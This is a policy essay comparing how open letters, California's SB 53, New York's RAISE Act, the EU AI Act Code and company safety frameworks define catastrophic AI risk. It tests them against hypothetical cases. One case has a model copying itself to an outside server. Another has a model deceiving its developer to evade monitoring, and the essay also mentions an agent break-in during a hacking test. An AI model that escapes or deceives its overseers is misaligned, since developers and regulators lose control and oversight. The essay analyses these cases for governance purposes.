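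The signers of the 2023 sentence split over a specific proposal. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported more than 50,000 signatures. Hinton and Bengio also signed the call for a ban, but the heads of the three companies didn't. They may have thought that a ban wouldn't work, that it would mean giving up too much, or that their own companies were the safest ones to build such a system. Their signatures on the 2023 sentence don't show which, because people with any of these views could have signed it.

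The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was more specific. In it, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They added that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

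The signatories asked for the ability to slow AI down, not for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects some of their reasons, including those of four OpenAI employees. Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing AI would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Leo Gao wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Micah Carroll wanted the option of an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a signatory who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping.

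They could sign the same letter partly because it was vague about the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" might refer to today's models breaking out of their test environments or to future machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but he thought this was the right choice because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures. Even so, by a rough count he quotes, only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed. The letter therefore shows that a coalition was possible, but it doesn't show what most employees believed.

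The vagueness does little harm while the only decision is whether to start work, since a reliable way to check whether a rival country has stopped training a model would be useful to both Gao and Ball. The vagueness will matter more once somebody has to decide when to use the tools. Better containment might satisfy a signatory who was thinking of break-outs, but it wouldn't satisfy one who was thinking of superintelligence. The vagueness could also affect which tools to build, since slowing the largest companies does nothing about a terrorist who already has a model on his own computer.

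The companies had just disagreed about that kind of danger. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* observed that the same labs had championed openness only days before the pacing letter. But the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had not signed a letter about open-weights models. Its chief executive responded by warning about authoritarian governments, cyberattacks and biological weapons, though he also said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such models. Employees who disagreed about open weights could still agree about pacing, because signing the pacing letter didn't require them to take a position on misuse.

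### The same categories and a different forecast

Clear definitions don't always reduce a disagreement. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort the dangers of AI into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. People who want governments to prepare to halt AI development use nearly the same categories, and Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of misalignment is an ordinary one. But the two groups recommend almost opposite policies.

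They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to find uses for a new technology and learn to trust it. This affects what they recommend for each danger. They expect market forces and safety regulation to deal with most accidents. Arms races between companies are an old problem that regulators have solved in other industries, and they point out that Waymo, a self-driving car company known for safety, has outlasted more reckless competitors. They leave military AI out of their analysis. They think the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model, since a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud.

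Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements ruled it out. They expect that a system that took its orders too literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. A system that deliberately behaved well until it had power would be harder to catch, but they regard detection as an engineering problem and expect AI itself to provide better detectors.

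So they want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and to reject "nonproliferation", which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They divide policies for resilience into four groups. The first three, which include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government, should help whatever AI turns out to be. The fourth includes promoting competition and releasing models openly. They admit that the policies in this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, but still recommend them cautiously. Someone who believes in superintelligence could accept the first three groups but would probably want the opposite of the fourth.

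Part of the dispute is about the word "superintelligence". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the idea is confused, because people with tools are already far more powerful than people without them. But much of the disagreement would remain if nobody used the word. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Either prediction could turn out wrong, however "superintelligence" is defined. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that it disputes, and most of them concern how fast AI will improve and spread, whether control without alignment is enough, and how early to prepare.

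Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to the second question in the procedure. They argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events, as with car insurance, or a precise model, as with poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. Ruth and Colin could partly answer this objection by ranking the causes and checking whether their votes depend on the exact numbers. The objection to cost-benefit calculation is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Someone who agrees will answer the fifth question by saying that a licence for building AI is illegitimate, however much it reduces the risk.

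A later exchange shows that people can agree about AI's economic effects but disagree about how governments should respond to its risks. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs and growth slowly, as a normal technology would, but thought that its risks justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their views on jobs and on misuse rest on separate arguments. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can use AI to attack the hospital without such a delay, so slow economic change is not evidence that misuse will be rare. Their view on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares.

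They also define "extraordinary", which Thompson had left vague. They suggest that an intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Much of the remaining disagreement resembles the dispute between Ruth and Colin. Kapoor and Narayanan think that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones would gain a few months at most. They grant that those months could give defenders useful time to prepare. If the gap were five years, restrictions would protect hospitals for much longer, and that part of their argument would be weaker. Researchers can measure the gap for a particular kind of attack by recording when a restricted model first manages it and when a downloadable model first does.

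## Writing the definition into laws and company rules

A company that faces penalties under a law needs to know which risks the law covers, whereas people can sign a letter about "emerging risks" without agreeing on what those risks are. In a law, the definition of catastrophe determines which dangers a company must look for before it releases a model and which events it must report afterwards. California, New York, the European Union and the leading AI companies have each written such a definition. The duties that depend on these definitions range from publishing a document to keeping a model off the market.

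### California's definition, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

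In AGORA's copy of the statute, a danger counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. The developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or release of the model, would materially contribute to the harm.
3. More than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or the cost of damaged or lost property exceeds $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
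5. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The law requires both a harm and a cause, though either kind of harm is enough, and so is any one of the causes. Summaries often obscure this requirement. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the definition as setting a high threshold for harm and "also" including behaviours such as evading control, as if evasion alone were enough. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* gives the same impression by listing the harms and causes in New York's bill one after another. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 instead left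 out the causes and described catastrophic risks by their casualties and cost.

A reader who misunderstands how the statute combines harms and causes can badly miscount the incidents it covers. Suppose that, of 100 bad incidents a company can imagine, 10 would cross the harm threshold, 40 would involve a listed cause, and 6 would do both. The statute covers only those 6, because it requires both. A reader who thinks either one is enough would count 44, and a reader who overlooks the cause requirement would count 10.

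The statute's grammar is ambiguous because the words "arising from a single incident" come straight after the property damage. A lawyer could argue that they apply only to property and that 50 deaths count however they happen. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, applies them to deaths as well. It lists the deaths and the damage and then explains that "such harm" must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the listed things.

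Some risks don't count even if they meet every condition. One exclusion covers information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This makes marginal risk a legal test, which compares the model with sources such as libraries and search engines. A developer can't defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, so the law wouldn't cover a lawful military operation that killed thousands with a model's help. A third covers harm to which the model didn't materially contribute when it was combined with other software, which mostly repeats the second condition. Falls in share prices don't count as property damage, so if a hospital chain lost $2 billion in market value after an attack, none of that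 loss would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

### What the definition triggers

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The law doesn't forbid a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

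The company chooses the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, though its framework must explain how it sets them. If it breaks its own framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. A cautious company that makes many commitments therefore has more that it could be penalized for breaking than a company that makes few. The committee called this a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards.

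The reporting rules use a separate term, "critical safety incident". Developers must report such an incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, but also some much smaller events. If a company loses control of a model and one person is injured, it must report that. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

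SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The definition used for reporting covers unauthorised access to a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. The definition in the whistleblower section also covers access that leads to property damage, and it applies to foundation models in general instead of only the largest. An engineer who manages the risk of weight thefts that would damage property but injure nobody therefore works on critical safety incidents under the whistleblower definition but not under the reporting one. The drafters may have intended this difference, but it looks more like they amended one definition and forgot to amend the other.

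### How the wording changed in Sacramento

The same committee analysed an earlier version of the bill in July 2025, in a paper also titled *SB 53* (2025). That version had a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" and defined a catastrophic risk as one in which such a capability could cause enough harm.

| Element | July 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
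| Extent of the event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts one or assists in one | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury |

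The enacted law halved the number of deaths required, but every other change in the table narrowed the definition. If the criminal in the hospital attack directed his AI system step by step, neither version covers the attack. The July draft included attacks directed this way but required more than 60 deaths. The enacted law excludes them, although 60 deaths would meet its threshold. If 120 people had died, the draft would have covered the attack, but the enacted law still wouldn't.

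Much of the narrowing followed a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, who opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They called its three overlapping terms "vague and contradictory" and asked for a single set of criteria. They objected that criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from ordinary software, so "assist in a cyberattack" didn't identify a danger specific to advanced AI. They also argued that "scheme, or course of conduct" contradicted "single incident" and greatly expanded the bill. The committee's September analysis lists the new exclusions and the merging of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It doesn't list the halved death threshold, which broadened the bill.

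The trade groups got only some of the changes they wanted. They had suggested leaving out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats, but the law still covers extortion, theft by false pretence and autonomous cyberattacks. The legislature also kept evasion of human control, which another opponent thought too abstract because a company might face an investigation over what a model could do instead of what it had done.

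Their complaint about vagueness had some merit, since "limited human intervention" could mean one approval or twenty. The amendment changed the threshold but didn't make it much clearer, because "no meaningful human oversight" is also a matter of degree. If an AI agent asks its user to approve a plan and then works alone for six hours, a court would have to decide whether that one approval was meaningful.

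The same groups also objected that the bill was too narrow in exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties. They argued that this would miss small developers of dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, but left the issue for later legislation.

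### New York's two versions

New York's legislators passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm could result from more than one incident. It had to come through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that, if done by a person, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

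New York's test of causation was stricter than California's. When another person did the harm, it counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that terrorists will use its model to kill 10,000 people, an expected toll of ten deaths. In California, the developer would have to treat this as a catastrophic risk if one in a thousand is enough to be "material". Under New York's test, a judge could decide that the attack was too unlikely to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities.

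A strict test made more sense in New York because a company that misread the definition there could lose a product, whereas in California it would more likely have left something out of a document. New York's June text prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

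Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to use much of California's text and keep several of New York's provisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

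The amending bill's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, including the exclusions (New York State Senate, 2026). The bill also drops the ban on deployment. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and must describe "in detail" how they handle risks. According to Gluck, the new maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

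New York broadened the definition by halving the casualty threshold, dropping the "probable consequence" test, and adding evasion of control as a cause. The same bill also added the single-incident condition, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, and removed the state's power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Someone who compared only the definitions in the two versions would probably misjudge which version requires more of companies.

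*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027. Both states' laws face federal pressure. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

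### Europe's broad term and short list

The EU's AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the models. The market effect must result either from how many people the models reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a list of causes. A bloodless coup or a disaster that unfolded over ten years could meet it.

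The numbers in the European scheme describe the model. The default threshold is 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's. According to the committee's analysis, regulators may also consider other measures, such as how many people use a model, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model below the threshold.

A company couldn't plan a safety test around "society as a whole", so the EU had experts draft a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show they comply. The version published in July 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

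The drafters and their critics disagreed about where fundamental rights belonged. The first draft, in November 2024, had large-scale discrimination on its main list of risks. By the third, in March 2025, the drafters had moved such risks to an optional list. Civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected, because the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights. The shorter list also has a basis in the Act, because a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and even a very simple hiring program can discriminate. In the final Code, fundamental rights are one of five areas that companies must consider when they look for further risks. The examples include discrimination and concentration of power, but neither is among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

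Concentrated power is arguably a better candidate for the main list than discrimination. A weak model can reject job applicants unfairly, but it probably couldn't replace the officials whose refusal to cooperate would stop a coup. Applying the high-impact capabilities test consistently would have given the drafters good reason to separate the two.

### What the companies adopted

Unlike laws, company frameworks set levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, so the definition of catastrophe mostly determines which abilities companies test for.

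OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which the 2023 version had tracked. It planned to address political manipulation through its rules for model behaviour and use and by investigating misuse, and it thought many problems of persuasion needed society-wide solutions.

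Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework defined this as the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. The company said the addition put its research on manipulation into practice. The framework also covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and misaligned systems that might undermine human control. It gave no number for "severe harm", and the outside reviewers of the company's safety case had to choose their own.

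OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not have disagreed much about how persuasive their models were. OpenAI's criteria include whether a harm is measurable and whether it is sudden or irreversible, and the slow distortion of public debate fits neither criterion well. Google DeepMind was concerned about manipulation in particular high-stakes settings, which is easier to test for. A company that defines severe harm only by deaths and financial losses also has less reason to track persuasion than one that leaves "severe" undefined.

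Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, used numbers similar to OpenAI's but counted only catastrophes that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic set formal thresholds for weapons and for AI systems that can do AI research. It kept cyberattacks under review without a threshold, and replaced the earlier threshold for models that can survive and copy themselves with a "checkpoint" that leads to further testing.

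In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), Kasirzadeh criticised definitions of this kind because they apply to one model at a time and so miss indirect causes and interactions between systems. In her story of accumulating harms, no single model directly causes the collapse, so every company could pass its own test while the danger grew.

Later texts cover indirect causes better than they cover interactions between AI systems. The California and New York laws require only that a model materially contribute to the harm, and the EU counts incidents that a model leads to indirectly. But both state laws still require a single incident in which a particular model does one of the listed things. Suppose two companies' trading agents react to each other and cause a $5 billion crash in the value of commodities. Each company might find its own agent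 harmless when tested alone, and no one has a duty to test the pair. The EU Code goes further by having signatories consider whether a model might collude or come into conflict with other AI systems, but it still leaves each company to assess its own model.

### Four cases

The hospital attack is the first of four test cases for these texts, and the other three show different gaps. In the second case, hospitals rely on a general-purpose model to prescribe a common drug, and 3,000 patients die over five years because the model recommends slightly too high a dose. In the third, a faction uses a model to forge evidence against judges and cancel an election, and takes permanent control of a country without killing anyone. In the fourth, a model copies itself to a rented server outside the company, and engineers delete the copy the next day, before it does any damage.

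The table shows whether the developer would have to report each case, assuming the law applies to the company and the model. Some entries depend on how a court would interpret the law's wording.

| Case | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attack | Yes, if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Too few deaths for critical harm, but yes if unauthorised use showed an increased risk of it | Yes, within 10 days |
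| Slow overdoses | No | Only if the model prescribed by itself and a person who did the same would have been grossly negligent | Yes, once the company has good reason to suspect the model |
| Takeover without deaths | No | Only if unauthorised use showed an increased risk of critical harm | Yes, as a breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
| Escape without damage | Only if the model deceived its developer, outside a test of such behaviour, in a way that showed materially increased risk | Yes, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Yes, within 5 days |

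The overdoses kill 50 times as many people as the hospital attack, but they don't meet two of California's conditions. Each death is a separate incident, and an innocent dosing error isn't a listed cause, so deleting "single incident" wouldn't be enough to cover them. The patients' families would still have a remedy under other laws on medicines and medical negligence. But the model's developer would have no duty to look for the pattern, even though it might be the only party able to see prescriptions from every hospital.

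The takeover falls outside both American laws because nobody dies and no property is lost. If the faction also stole more than $1 billion, the takeover would meet the harm threshold, but California's law would still apply only if the model had acted without meaningful oversight, and the plotters would presumably supervise it closely.

The June version of the RAISE Act covered the escape more clearly than the law that replaced it, because it named the "escape of the model weights" as a possible safety incident. California's July draft would also have required companies to report any unauthorised transfer of weights. Under the enacted laws, whether the company must report the escape depends on how the model got out. The company may have to report it if the model lied to the engineers monitoring it, but probably doesn't have to if the model found an open network connection.

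It is unclear whether the exemption would cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A lawyer could argue either that OpenAI had designed its hacking test to elicit the behaviour or that the test wasn't designed to find out whether agents would evade monitoring. The exemption exists so that companies won't avoid difficult tests for fear of having to report the results, but it works less well when a test reveals something its designers weren't looking for.

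Large developers in California have to plan for a model evading oversight inside the company, even when no report is due. An escape could therefore show that a company had broken its own framework, or it might appear in the next quarterly summary. Officials would learn of it later, and perhaps in less detail, than if a report had been due.

The three company frameworks would apply before any of these events, if at all, and none was designed to catch a dosing error. OpenAI's 2025 version could require safeguards on a model with strong hacking skills, even though 60 deaths are far below its threshold for severe harm. It had no tracked category for the overdoses or the takeover, and it listed self-copying and undermining safeguards as research subjects, without fixed safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework covered cyberattacks and misaligned systems, and its manipulation category might have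 covered part of the takeover. Anthropic's 2024 version would have kept the hospital attacker's hacking skills under review, and its checkpoint for autonomous abilities might have led to more tests before the escape.

### Checks for a drafter

A drafter can catch many of these problems by numbering the conditions and stating whether all of them or any one of them must be met. If two lawyers then disagree about whether a case is covered, they can say which condition they read differently. In SB 53, moving "in a single incident" in front of both kinds of harm would remove the doubt about whether the phrase applies to deaths.

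A drafter must also decide when several events count as one. California's July draft used "scheme, or course of conduct", which the trade groups found too open-ended. A drafter could add up events that have the same cause and happen within 12 months. That would cover many serial attacks, but not a criminal who kills 60 people evenly over three years, since no 12 months would contain more than about 20 deaths. A three-year period would cover that case, but it would also cover more ordinary crime and lead to more arguments about what counts as the same cause.

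The strictness of the causal test should also match the consequences of meeting it. New York's "probable consequence" test suited a law that could keep a product off the market, but it would be a poor way to decide what a company should investigate, because the most serious disasters are usually improbable. "Materially contribute" is better for that purpose. If a legislature later attached a ban to that phrase, it would need to reconsider the wording.

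SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which companies and models the law covers. The department must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law applies to it, how complicated that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These checks are useful, but the department doesn't have to apply them to the definition of "catastrophic risk." Deaths and property damage would do fairly well on them, while "meaningful" oversight would do worse, because outsiders can count deaths more easily than they can reconstruct who was monitoring an AI agent at a given time.

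Finally, a drafter should check how the text treats an event that nearly became a catastrophe. If a company must report only after somebody is hurt, officials will learn little from the near misses that could have warned them. The committee's September analysis says that one of the concessions to opponents was to limit some incident categories to events that cause actual harm. This saved companies some paperwork but removed a source of warnings.

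### The case for each kind of definition

The case for a narrow definition is strongest when a company can be punished for misjudging what the definition covers. Hochul's objection about specificity is serious, because a law against risks to "society as a whole" would give prosecutors great discretion and leave developers unsure how to comply. With a short list, engineers also know what to test. The EU in effect accepted this when it supplemented its broad definition with a Code that specifies four risks.

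The case for a broad definition is that legislators don't know which catastrophe is coming. A list written in 2025 covers the risks people feared then, and changing a statute takes time. The EU can revise its Code without amending the AI Act, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another bill to cover the takeover or the overdoses. Companies can change their lists fastest, but the persuasion example shows that they can remove risks as quickly as they add them.

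These arguments support using different definitions for different duties more strongly than they support choosing one definition for all of them. An unnecessary incident report takes up some hours of staff time, so it makes sense to require reports for a wide range of events, including a harmless escape. A wrongly imposed ban could make a company lose a product that took years to build, so a ban needs a narrower trigger and a stricter causal test. The June version of the RAISE Act came close to this arrangement, with a demanding definition of critical harm for the ban and a looser definition of safety incidents for reports.

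A bill introduced in New York in May 2026 would add flexibility in another way, by requiring a state office to set minimum standards for large developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year (New York State Senate, 2026). The reviews would take account of new incidents, technical advances and changes in the scientific understanding of catastrophic risk. Minimum standards would address the weakness of letting companies choose their own. But the office would still use the statutory definition that New York took from California. That definition would give it no basis for making anyone plan for the 3,000 overdoses, even if it demanded better protection against an unsupervised cyberattack every year.
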